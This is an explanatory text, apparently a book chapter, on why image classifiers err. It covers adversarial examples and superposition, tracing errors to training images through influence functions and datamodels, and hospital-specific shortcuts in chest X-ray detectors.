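Two adversarial examples can look alike and have different causes. To tell them apart, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. If an altered picture also changes the copies' answers, they count it as using features of the data. Otherwise, they count it as exploiting a bug in one network. When the permitted change was very small, a sizeable share of the successful attacks exploited bugs, but larger changes mostly used features. The method assumes that copies share features but not bugs, and a separate test gives this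 some support. Crawford and colleagues took pictures that fooled only one network and flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured them. The network then classified 86 per cent of them correctly, compared with less than 5 per cent of ordinary adversarial examples.

Non-robust features may also cause errors on unaltered photographs. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of ordinary test images that robust networks classify more accurately than standard networks do, and attributes the difference to such features. The existence of the set is weak evidence, because any two networks will disagree about some photographs, so the argument depends on the mechanism the paper proposes.

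### More features than dimensions

The other explanation is based on how a network stores its features. A layer with two activations can have only two directions at right angles to each other, so the direction of a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and the effect of one feature on the reading of another is called interference.

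Suppose a layer with two activations stores three features, *fur*, *stripes* and *feathers*, in directions 120 degrees apart:

fur = (1, 0)

stripes = (−0.5, 0.87)

feathers = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads a feature by multiplying the activations by the two numbers in that feature's direction and adding the results. Each feature then contributes its full value to its own reading and minus half its value to each of the other two. For example:

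reading of feathers = feathers − (0.5 × fur) − (0.5 × stripes)

| Picture | Actual fur, stripes, feathers | Readings of fur, stripes, feathers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5, 0.3, 0 | 0.35, 0.05, −0.4 |
| Fur and stripes each lowered by 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.25, −0.05, −0.2 |
| Feathers raised by 0.2 instead | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.25, −0.05, −0.2 |

Lowering *fur* and *stripes* by 0.2 each raises the reading of *feathers* by 0.2, although the picture contains no feathers. The last two rows have identical readings because their activations are identical, so nothing later in the network can distinguish a little less fur and stripes from a little more feathers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives an extreme case of the same arrangement, in which the activations are the same when all three features are fully present as when none are.

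Real layers have many more features with much smaller overlaps. If 100 features each overlap with *feathers* by 0.05, raising each by only 0.1 raises the *feathers* reading by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. This is unlikely in an ordinary photograph, because few features are present at once and their effects partly cancel. Networks can also learn to ignore weak readings. An adversarial change can defeat both protections by moving many features slightly in whichever direction raises the reading.

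*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that superposition arises in very small networks. These networks had to compress a list of features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct it. When every feature was usually present, a network with two dimensions kept only the two most important of five features. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so the overlaps between them do little harm.

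As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial changes, and this vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. An error in these networks is a poor reconstruction, not a wrong label. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

### From toy networks to image classifiers

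Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, made a stronger case, with four lines of evidence:

1. In theory, superposition can explain the main known facts about adversarial examples, including why they look like noise.
2. In toy networks, increasing superposition generally increased vulnerability.
3. In toy networks, adversarial training reduced superposition.
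4. In ResNet18, an image classifier, adversarial training reduced an indirect measure of superposition.

The toy networks had 100 features and 20 dimensions. Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how rare the features were. Vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, an exception to its relationship with superposition, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

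Nobody knows how to change the amount of superposition in a real classifier and see whether its vulnerability changes, so ResNet18 could only be tested in the other direction, by checking whether more robust versions have less superposition. Gorton and Lewis couldn't measure superposition directly either, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of several versions of the network. The activations of the more robust versions were easier to reconstruct, and they could think of no other reason for this than reduced superposition. A strong attack also nearly tripled the number of active features in the last stage of the network, from 126 to 351, though a simpler attack hardly changed it. We would expect both the easier reconstruction and the increase in active features if attacks exploit interference, but neither shows that interference caused any particular wrong label.

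*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) measured superposition differently, using sparse autoencoders to estimate how many neurons a layer would need to store its features without interference. Adversarial training increased this number while making the network more robust when the task was simple and the network had plenty of capacity, but the number fell on harder tasks or in smaller networks. The ResNet18 result may therefore be correct for that network without being a general rule.

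*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that superposition can cause classification errors. It uses an invented task in which each input number is evidence for one class and the right label is the class with the largest total, so the right label can be recalculated after any change without relying on human judgment. When a network had fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded, and their changes to the input closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features. When it had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the right label.

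Stevinson and colleagues then trained transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the logits. One attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also lowered the logit for *horse* and raised the one for *ship*, as expected from the overlaps between those classes. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects of attacks was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and 0.16 when it had ten.

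The high figure comes from an artificial network that classified only 58.7 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly. Without a narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 under mild weight decay, a common training method that keeps weights small. It rose to 0.79 under strong weight decay, which made the network use far fewer dimensions. So when a network isn't short of dimensions, overlaps between classes explain little of what an attack does. Overlaps between features in earlier layers might explain more, but the main experiments covered only the networks' last step.

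Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. Nakkiran's black and white pictures seem to be a case without superposition, since the task requires only one feature, brightness.

### Rivals, or cause and means

Any explanation has to account for transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool others. Ilyas and colleagues argue that transfer happens because networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile features. They therefore predicted that the kinds of network that learned most from the relabelled pictures would also be the easiest to fool with examples made for the first network. The prediction held across the five kinds they tested.

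If superposition is responsible, attacks should transfer between networks that arrange their features similarly. In the invented task, Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly features were correlated. Attacks transferred 5 per cent of the time when features were unrelated and each network arranged them differently, and 98 per cent of the time when strong correlations forced nearly the same arrangement on every network. So this explanation of transfer also depends on the data.

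| Question | Fragile features in the data | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Why do attacks transfer? | Both networks learned the same fragile features | Correlations in the data led both networks to similar arrangements |
| Would unlimited data of the same kind help? | No, because the features really do predict the label | Not necessarily, because sharing dimensions may still be the best use of limited room |
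| Would a separate dimension for every feature help? | No, because the network would still use the fragile features | Yes, because interference would disappear |

Unlimited data would distinguish both explanations from a bug like the one in Nakkiran's example, which came from fitting a limited number of wrong labels, but it would not distinguish them from each other. The success of adversarial training doesn't distinguish them either. Such training usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered photographs, which should happen whether the network gives up predictive features or storage space.

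They differ in the last row. The invented task can't show which is right, because Stevinson and colleagues designed its inputs to contain no fragile features. Nobody knows how many features a real classifier has to represent.

The two explanations may also describe one process, in which the data contain fragile features and superposition lets the network store them. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested this idea in toy networks with 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 faint features, and superposition fell because there were fewer features to store. But the permitted change to the input was several times the full strength of a faint feature, so it could easily swamp them all. The result shows how the two explanations could fit together, but not that they do in a photograph classifier.

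*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), a second reply to the original paper, showed that the definition of a non-robust feature allows for mixtures of a robust, useful part and a fragile, useless one. The reading of *fur* in the example above also mixes the actual fur with some interference from stripes and feathers. A feature might therefore be robust in the photograph and become fragile only because of how the network stores it. Stevinson and colleagues make a similar point, that the same feature could be robust in one arrangement and fragile in another.

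The relabelling experiment limits how much this can explain. If the altered part of each feature were useless, as in Goh's mixtures, the new network would have learned nothing useful from it. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the interference comes from other features that are useful in themselves. To check this for a single error, one could find the features that changed the network's answer from *panda* to *gibbon* and test whether they also predict gibbons in unaltered photographs. If they do, the data explain why the network uses those features, and superposition may explain why such a small change had such a large effect. If they don't, the fragile features of the data can't explain that error.

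### Real patterns, noise and artefacts

Both explanations assume that *gibbon* is the wrong answer. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that we need to know more about the patterns a network responds to before judging its response. People had mostly treated these patterns as either noise or real regularities in the data. Buckner added a third possibility, that some are artefacts, systematic patterns produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world.

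One of his examples is the Doppler effect, which makes the pitch of a train's horn seem to fall as the train passes. A naive listener might conclude that the horn itself has changed, but somebody who understands the effect can use it to measure speed. An artefact can contain real information and still mislead people who don't know where it comes from. Whether it is a nuisance can also depend on what someone is trying to do.

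But some patterns may be real regularities that people can't perceive. Many animals have four kinds of colour-detecting cells in their eyes, where most people have three, and they see differences in a bird's plumage that we can't. Buckner suggests that networks may similarly detect patterns in proteins or particle collisions that no person would notice. It would be a mistake to reject such a pattern merely because it looks like noise to us. Philosophers have long disputed why some properties are suitable for science and others are not. Willard Van Orman Quine's answer was that evolution has made us sensitive to useful ones, but he also expected mature sciences to stop relying on our natural sense of similarity.

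*Gibbon* counts as an error because people still see a panda, and human perception seems the right standard here. The label is supposed to name the animal that was photographed, and the added pattern didn't come from a gibbon, even if the same pattern usually does. Errors are harder to identify when people can't check the answer by looking. If a network predicts a protein's shape from a pattern that nobody can recognise, we need some theory of which patterns count as evidence about proteins before we can call its response a mistake.

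To develop such a theory, Buckner first proposes sorting non-robust features into kinds. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) starts this work by distinguishing small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with robust features from patterns that are only quirks of a dataset. Buckner also recommends looking for the same pattern with several methods, as sociologists do when they don't fully trust any one method. A pattern that only one kind of network finds is more likely to be an artefact of that kind of network. Attacks transfer between five kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10, which is some evidence that the patterns in that dataset are not such artefacts. But all five learned from the same photographs, so attacks that exploit a quirk in how people collected or processed those photographs would transfer too.

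## A sheep classified as a dog, traced to training images

One way to explain an error is to try to find the training photographs that contributed to it. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, studied a photograph of a sheep that a classifier labelled *dog*. They had taken a classifier pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on Pascal VOC 2012, which has 20 classes. They ranked the Pascal VOC training photographs by how much each seemed to harm the classifier's prediction for the sheep. The two ranked most harmful were a picture of a dalmatian, which looks rather like the sheep, and a picture of a dog and a sheep together.

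The ranking compares the changes that different photographs would make to the weights. Training on a photograph and its label moves the weights a little in some direction. Suppose the network has only two weights. Training on the misclassified photograph with its correct label, *sheep*, would change them by −3 and 4 (in some tiny unit), while training on the dalmatian would change them by 4 and −3. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two changes:

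(−3 × 4 + 4 × −3) / (5 × 5) = −0.96

Each 5 is the length of one of the changes. A score of 1 means that the two photographs change the weights in the same direction, and −1 means that they change them in opposite directions. The score here is −0.96, so a step of training on the dalmatian changes the weights in almost exactly the opposite direction to a step towards the right answer for the sheep.

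Bacha and George mapped which parts of a training photograph matter by calculating how much this score would change if each pixel changed slightly. A single map is noisy, so they averaged the maps for many copies of the photograph with random noise added. In the picture of both animals, the averaged map highlighted the dog.

Bacha and George didn't retrain the network without those two photographs, so we don't know whether it would then have recognised the sheep. Their main test was on CIFAR-10. For each of 50 test images, they took the 20 images that ranked as most helpful among some they had held back from training. They kept only the pixels that the map marked as most important, replaced the rest with an average colour, and trained the network on the result for one more step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.08 on average when they kept the top fifth of the pixels, and rose by 0.08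 when they kept a random fifth. The maps therefore do find pixels that matter. But the test didn't include harmful images, and it measured the effect of one extra training step rather than that of the original training.

### Leaving one example out

The counterfactual question is how the network would have classified the sheep if engineers had trained it without the dalmatian and changed nothing else. Training again without one example is called leave-one-out retraining, and one can do it by hand if the classifier is small enough.

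Suppose a classifier assigns each number to whichever of two classes has the closer average. The training examples for class A are 1, 2 and 3, and those for class B are 8, 9 and a mislabelled 1. The averages are 2 and 6, so the boundary is at 4. A test value of 4.5 belongs to A, but it is above the boundary, so the classifier assigns it to B.

| Example left out | Average of A | Average of B | Boundary | Answer for 4.5 |
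|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 4 | B |
| 1 from A | 2.5 | 6 | 4.25 | B |
| 2 from A | 2 | 6 | 4 | B |
| 3 from A | 1.5 | 6 | 3.75 | B |
| 8 from B | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | B |
| 9 from B | 2 | 4.5 | 3.25 | B |
| Mislabelled 1 from B | 2 | 8.5 | 5.25 | A |

Removing the mislabelled 1 corrects the error, and no other single removal does. Based on the table, moving the 1 to class A seems a better repair than deleting it. That puts the boundary at 5.125, and the classifier again outputs A.

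Searching for the training examples most similar to 4.5 would not have found the one that caused the error. The most similar is the 3, and the mislabelled 1 is as far away as the correctly labelled one. Likewise, the dalmatian's resemblance to the sheep makes it a plausible cause of the sheep's misclassification, but doesn't show that it was one.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Retraining a large network once for every training image would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, instead used a method from statistics to estimate the result. They calculated how the weights would change if one example counted very slightly less in training, then scaled this up to leaving the example out altogether. The estimated change in the loss on a test photograph is:

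(1/n) × test gradient × H⁻¹ × training gradient

Here n is the number of training examples. The training gradient measures how the loss on the training example changes as each weight changes. It is large for examples that the network fits badly, so outliers and mislabelled examples tend to have a lot of influence. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss over the training set curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for the other examples, since removing one example hardly changes a weight that many others constrain. The test gradient converts the change in the weights into a change in the loss on the test photograph.

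To apply the formula to the mislabelled 1, we treat the average of class B as the only weight, so n is 3. We define the loss for each example as half its squared distance from that average. The training gradient is then 6 − 1 = 5, and H is 1. We want to know how far the boundary moves, which is half as far as the average, so we replace the test gradient with ½. The estimated shift is ⅓ × ½ × 1 × 5 = 0.83, which puts the boundary at 4.83, compared with the true figure of 5.25. The formula correctly predicts that the answer changes to A, but it underestimates the shift because each further reduction in how much the example counts moves the boundary more than the last.

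Koh and Liang also described a case where influence revealed more than the weights did. They trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict which of them would soon return to hospital. Only 24 were children under ten, and 3 of those had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 children who had not, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its weight for being a child didn't stand out, since 14 of the 127 weights were larger. But for one misclassified child, the four children left in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The three who had returned contributed to the error, and the fourth counted against it.

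This case was favourable because Koh and Liang had planted the cause themselves and the model was a logistic regression, which is simple enough for influence estimates to be accurate.

### What the estimates measure in deep networks

Estimates for deep networks are much less reliable. Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual effects for a network with just 2,616 weights. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks, often wrong for the deep network ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet.

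Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the mismatch to the comparison with retraining. The formula considers only small changes around the network's current weights, whereas training again from scratch may lead to very different weights. Continuing to train the existing network without the example is a closer comparison. But if the original training stopped early, the extra training also improves the fit to all the other examples, an effect unrelated to removing the example.

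Bae and colleagues therefore defined a third procedure, the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the trained network and adjusts the weights to raise the loss on one example, while keeping the weights and the network's other predictions close to what they were. They compared influence estimates with the results of all three procedures on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

| Network | Correlation with retraining from scratch | With continued training | With the third procedure |
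|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

They deleted only 20 training images per network, one at a time, so the individual low figures don't mean much. But the figures in the last column are all high. An influence estimate for the dalmatian would therefore show roughly what would happen if engineers made the finished network unlearn that image. Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled training images. However, the estimate doesn't show what the network would have answered if the dalmatian had never been in the training set.

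### Predictions from 300,000 networks

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) instead relied on retraining. They trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, at about 17 seconds per network. For every test image, they recorded each network's margin, which is the logit of the correct label minus the highest other logit. The margin is negative when the network is wrong.

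Ilyas and colleagues then fitted a simple formula, called a datamodel, to these results. It assigns a number to each training image and predicts the margin by adding up the numbers of the images included in training. The formula ignores interactions between images, but its predictions for new random halves had a correlation of over 0.99 with the average margin of networks trained on them. When they deleted chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.96.

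The formula makes it easy to look for a small set of training images on which an answer depends. Ilyas and colleagues did this for 300 random test images. For about half of them, deleting at most 250 specific training images was enough to make networks misclassify the test image on average. For a fifth, deleting fewer than 40 was enough. They checked this by retraining networks without the chosen images, and the result held for over 90 per cent of the 300. Mislabelling training images had a larger effect than deleting them, and 35 wrong labels were enough for half of the test images.

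These counts are for deletions that make a right answer wrong. Correcting an error might take more or fewer deletions, but one could search for them in the same way, by removing the images whose numbers lower the margin most.

Few people can train 300,000 networks to study an error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes TRAK, a method that requires less computation. It treats a trained network as approximately linear in its weights and averages the results from a small number of networks.

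### This network or the average network

Datamodels predict the average behavior of networks trained on a given set of images. A single network's behavior also depends on chance, because training usually starts from random weights and takes the images in a random order. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) estimated that, for a typical CIFAR-10 test image, the variance due to chance was 3.43 times the variance due to which training images were included.

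This makes it hard to judge the methods. Researchers usually grade them with the linear datamodeling score. They retrain a network without each of several random sets of images, rank the sets by their actual effect on the network's output for a test image, and compare this with the predicted ranking. A score of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. With a ratio of 3.43, a method that predicted the average network perfectly would correlate at only about 0.48 with the results of one training run per set. Averaging five runs per set would raise this to about 0.77.

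Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, removed the element of chance by fixing the starting weights and the order of the images, so that there is a definite answer to what this particular network would have done without certain images. Their method works backwards through training one step at a time and calculates exactly how a tiny change in each training image's importance would have affected the final loss on the test image. When they removed a random 1 per cent of CIFAR-10's training images, the method scored 0.96, while earlier methods scored about 0.25. The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier methods, which were designed to predict the average network.

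In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with ten differently seeded networks. MAGIC scored 0.91 with 1 per cent of the images removed and 0.78 with 5 per cent. Some decline is expected because MAGIC extrapolates from tiny changes, as the influence formula did for the mislabelled 1.

MAGIC also needs a lot of compute. Each test image requires its own pass back through training, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the network. Chen and colleagues' method, SPELL, reduces the compute needed for large numbers of test images by measuring combinations of them in a single pass. For 500 test images, it scored 0.34 with 50 passes and 0.45 with 100, again with 1 per cent of the training images removed. Engineers who want to explain one important error would do better to run MAGIC's exact calculation.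 They may have to modify the training procedure first, since MAGIC requires the final network to respond smoothly to small changes in the importance of each training image.

An exact answer about one training run may not apply to another. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) warns that rankings of training data may not hold for a run with a different random seed. Suppose a second network is trained on the same photographs from different starting weights and recognises the sheep. The dalmatian may still be a cause of the first network's error, but it can't explain why the two networks differ, because both learned from it.

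The ranking also depends on what one measures. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a model simple enough to calculate influences exactly. They got markedly different rankings when they measured effects on a label's logit instead of on the loss, and when they removed examples instead of changing their weight. A training photograph of a dog and a sheep together might raise the logits for both labels. It could then help explain why the network gave *dog* such a high score without explaining why *dog* scored higher than *sheep*.

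### Errors with many small causes

Many errors can't be traced to a single training image. If class B had included two mislabelled 1s, its average would be 4.75 and the boundary 3.375. Removing either one moves the boundary only to 4, so the classifier still gets 4.5 wrong. Removing both moves it to 5.25 and corrects the error. Leave-one-out retraining would identify neither 1 as the cause, just as the but-for test identifies neither a match nor a lightning bolt as the cause when each could have started the fire alone.

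The influence formula attributes some of the error to both examples, and adding the two estimates puts the boundary at 4.31 after both are removed. That shift is in the right direction but too small, so the estimate wrongly implies that the error would remain. Extrapolating from tiny changes becomes less reliable as the group of removed examples grows. Koh and Liang left open how to estimate the effect of a large group, such as all the patients from one hospital.

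A single training image can sometimes determine how a network classifies another image. Koh and Liang trained the last layer of a network on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, then tried to make it misclassify each of 591 test images it had classified correctly. For 335 of them, changing one training photograph too slightly for anyone to see was enough. But they had searched for the most damaging change, and 1,800 images is a small training set. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with 50,000 images, even a well-chosen set often had to contain a hundred or more to change a classification.

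When a cue appears throughout a dataset, like sand in photographs of camels, the cause of an error is spread over thousands of images, none of them unusual. A list of the top ten would be an arbitrary sample of those images. An engineer would learn more from what the images have in common.

Some of the cause of the sheep error may also lie outside the ranked photographs. The network had learned from ImageNet, which has many classes for dog breeds, before it saw any of the Pascal photographs, so it may already have been biased toward classifying images as dogs. Removing the dalmatian photograph from the later training wouldn't change any such bias.

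### What the network learned from the dalmatian

Even if retraining showed that the dalmatian had caused the error, we wouldn't know what the network had learned from it. It might have associated *dog* with a pale coat, with four thin legs or with something in the background. These explanations predict different errors. If the coat is responsible, the network should do better on brown sheep. The map for the picture of both animals narrows the possibilities by pointing to the dog, but it doesn't show which property of the dog mattered.

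The choice of ranking method adds to the uncertainty. When Bacha and George tried influence functions, the top images were often outliers that looked unrelated to the test photograph. They preferred the cosine score partly because it picks images that make sense to people. But an image can affect an answer without looking relevant. Koh and Liang found that one of the training images that most helped a network recognise a clownfish was a photograph of a dog. A method that favours similar-looking images might miss such a cause and identify a more plausible but false one.

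Changing a training image can show what a network learned from it. Koh and Liang adapted their formula to estimate the effect of altering a training example instead of removing it. For the four children in the hospital data, this showed that much of their influence came from the entry recording that they were children. With the dalmatian, somebody could darken its coat, retrain the network from the same starting point and see whether *dog* still scores higher than *sheep*.

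Bacha and George got a clearer result when they introduced the cause of the errors themselves. They added a red square to the corner of every training photograph of a sheep, but not to the photographs of cows. The network learned to rely on the square and often classified sheep without one as cows. For one such error, an ordinary heat map of the test photograph highlighted the sheep. It couldn't show the cause, because the cause was the missing square. The most influential training photographs were of sheep with red squares, and heat maps of those photographs highlighted the square.

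## A pneumonia detector that did worse at other hospitals

A network that detects pneumonia in one hospital's chest X-rays may not do as well with another's. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested this with 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and it did worse on X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals. Tracing a single error to a few training images wouldn't explain this drop, because the drop is a pattern across thousands of answers.

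The network gave each X-ray a score for pneumonia. Zech and colleagues measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without. A perfect network has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Source of the test X-rays | Share labelled pneumonia | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 10.3% | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 34.2% | 0.805 |
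| NIH alone | 1.2% | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 1.0% | 0.815 |

The network did better on the two hospitals' X-rays combined than on either hospital's alone. Pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai that ranking the combined X-rays only by hospital gives an AUC of 0.861.

A second network, trained to identify which hospital each X-ray came from, was right for over 99.9 per cent of those from Mount Sinai and NIH and 95.6 per cent of those from Indiana. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. But cropping out the token wouldn't have hidden the source of the NIH X-rays because, on average, about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

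The second network's success shows that the X-rays contain information about the hospital, but it doesn't show that the pneumonia network used that information. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, gives the same warning about newer models.

### How a hospital cue helps at home and hurts elsewhere

Suppose a cloudy patch appears in the lungs of 80 per cent of patients with pneumonia and 20 per cent of other patients. Hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays. At A, 400 of the patients have pneumonia, and at B only 20 do.

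| X-ray | With pneumonia | Without | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, patch | 320 | 120 | 73% |
| Hospital A, clear | 80 | 480 | 14% |
| Hospital B, patch | 16 | 196 | 8% |
| Hospital B, clear | 4 | 784 | 0.5% |

A network that learned these shares would score clear lungs from hospital A higher than cloudy lungs from hospital B. Its AUC on new X-rays from the two hospitals would be 0.90, compared with 0.80 for a network that looked only for the patch.

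At hospital C, 10 per cent of patients have pneumonia. Half of its X-rays look like A's and half like B's, perhaps because it has two makes of scanner, and pneumonia is equally common in both halves. The network that looks only for the patch still has an AUC of 0.80. The AUC of the network that also uses the hospital cue falls to 0.65, because it ranks some healthy people with clear lungs above pneumonia patients whose X-rays look like those from the hospital where pneumonia is rarer.

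If all of C's X-rays looked like B's, the cue would be the same for every patient and wouldn't affect their ranking. The AUC would be 0.80, lower than at home even though the network detects patches just as well. But its probabilities would be badly wrong. It would give a patient with a patch an 8 per cent chance of pneumonia, when the true figure at C is 31 per cent.

The real network's drop at Indiana looks more like this second case. Its AUC there was about the same as at Mount Sinai alone and higher than at NIH alone. It was also higher at Indiana than the AUCs of networks trained only on Mount Sinai (0.756) or only on NIH (0.725). So the drop from 0.931 seems to be mostly the loss of an advantage that came from mixing two hospitals. However, Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise.

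Zech and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the training data. They made five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5 per cent of the patients had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
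| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the gap between home and Indiana almost disappeared. This is good evidence that the difference in rates caused the gap, and finding that cause didn't require identifying a neuron. The evidence that unequal rates made the networks worse at Indiana is weaker, because the confidence intervals there overlap.

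This explanation doesn't account for every drop in score. The network trained only on NIH X-rays can't have learned to exploit a difference between hospitals, yet it scored 0.750 on new X-rays from NIH and 0.695 on those from Mount Sinai. Differences in patients or labels may have caused this drop. Many of Mount Sinai's patients were too ill to go to the radiology department, and the software that labelled its X-rays marked them as pneumonia even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

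### COVID detectors and chest drains

Two years later, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Their training data often combined X-rays of COVID patients from one source with X-rays of people without COVID from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on data combined this way and found that they lost half of their performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The same thing happened when the training X-rays with and without COVID came from a single region of Spain.

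Heat maps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, and the style of these letters differed between the sources. DeGrave and colleagues swapped these markers between an X-ray with COVID and one without. Each X-ray's score shifted towards the label associated with its new marker, and the shift was larger than in nearly all of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. They warned that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex at any hospital, and sex may be related to the chance of having COVID.

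Shortcuts remain a problem in newer medical networks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) studied large networks that researchers adapt to diagnose disease from tissue samples. All of them strongly represented the medical centre a sample came from. When classifiers built on these networks got a cancer type wrong, it was often because the sample resembled samples of other cancers from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that a later analysis of 20 such networks found none fully robust to differences between centres.

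Another well-known shortcut is the chest drain, a tube that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A network that relies on drains will tend to miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, report that an earlier network had an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. For a classifier built on MedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, they found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. But their drain labels were unreliable. They checked five X-rays that software had labelled as having no drain, and three had one.

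A data-level explanation can also suggest a repair. Kina and Petersen (2026) argue in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that ordinary training adjusts a network's scores to the disease rate in each group, as at hospitals A and B. Dividing the odds of disease for each X-ray by the odds for its group reverses this adjustment. For a patch at hospital A, the odds are 320 to 120, or 2.67, and dividing by the hospital's overall odds of 400 to 600, or 0.67, gives 4. At B, 16/196 divided by 20/980 is also 4, so the patch counts equally at both hospitals.

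Kina and Petersen trained networks on data in which drains usually went with collapsed lungs. They then tested them on cases where the presence or absence of a drain was misleading, such as a patient with a collapsed lung but no drain, or the reverse. The AUC was 0.23, far worse than guessing. Recalibrating the scores separately for patients with and without drains raised it to 0.73 without any retraining, so the networks must already have contained useful information about the lungs. However, recalibration lowered the AUC from 0.995 to 0.73 on cases where the drain indicated the right answer. It also works only if someone already suspects that the networks rely on drains and can check whether each new patient has one.

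### Finding images that fail together

If nobody suspects a particular cue, one can look for groups of errors that have something in common. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, developed a method for concept bottleneck models. These networks first predict whether each of a list of named concepts is present in an image, then choose a label using only those predictions. The method has three steps:

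1. Take the misclassified images, set each concept to present or absent, and see how much the network's answer changes. Keep the concepts that matter most for each class.
2. Group the errors by their scores for those concepts, favouring groups in which the network got the same concepts right or wrong.
3. Describe each group by the concepts that most affect whether an image belongs to it.

Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with known failing groups. For each known group, they took the best-matching group the method had found and counted how many of its ten most typical images belonged to the known group.

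| Dataset | Known failing groups | CB-SLICE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds on water, water birds on land | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| CelebA | Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| MNIST-Sum | Pairs of 1s that are not red, pairs of 2s | 0.95 | 0.50 |

These scores are for networks that learned the concepts first and then the labels. When networks learned both together, CB-SLICE scored between 0.83 and 1.

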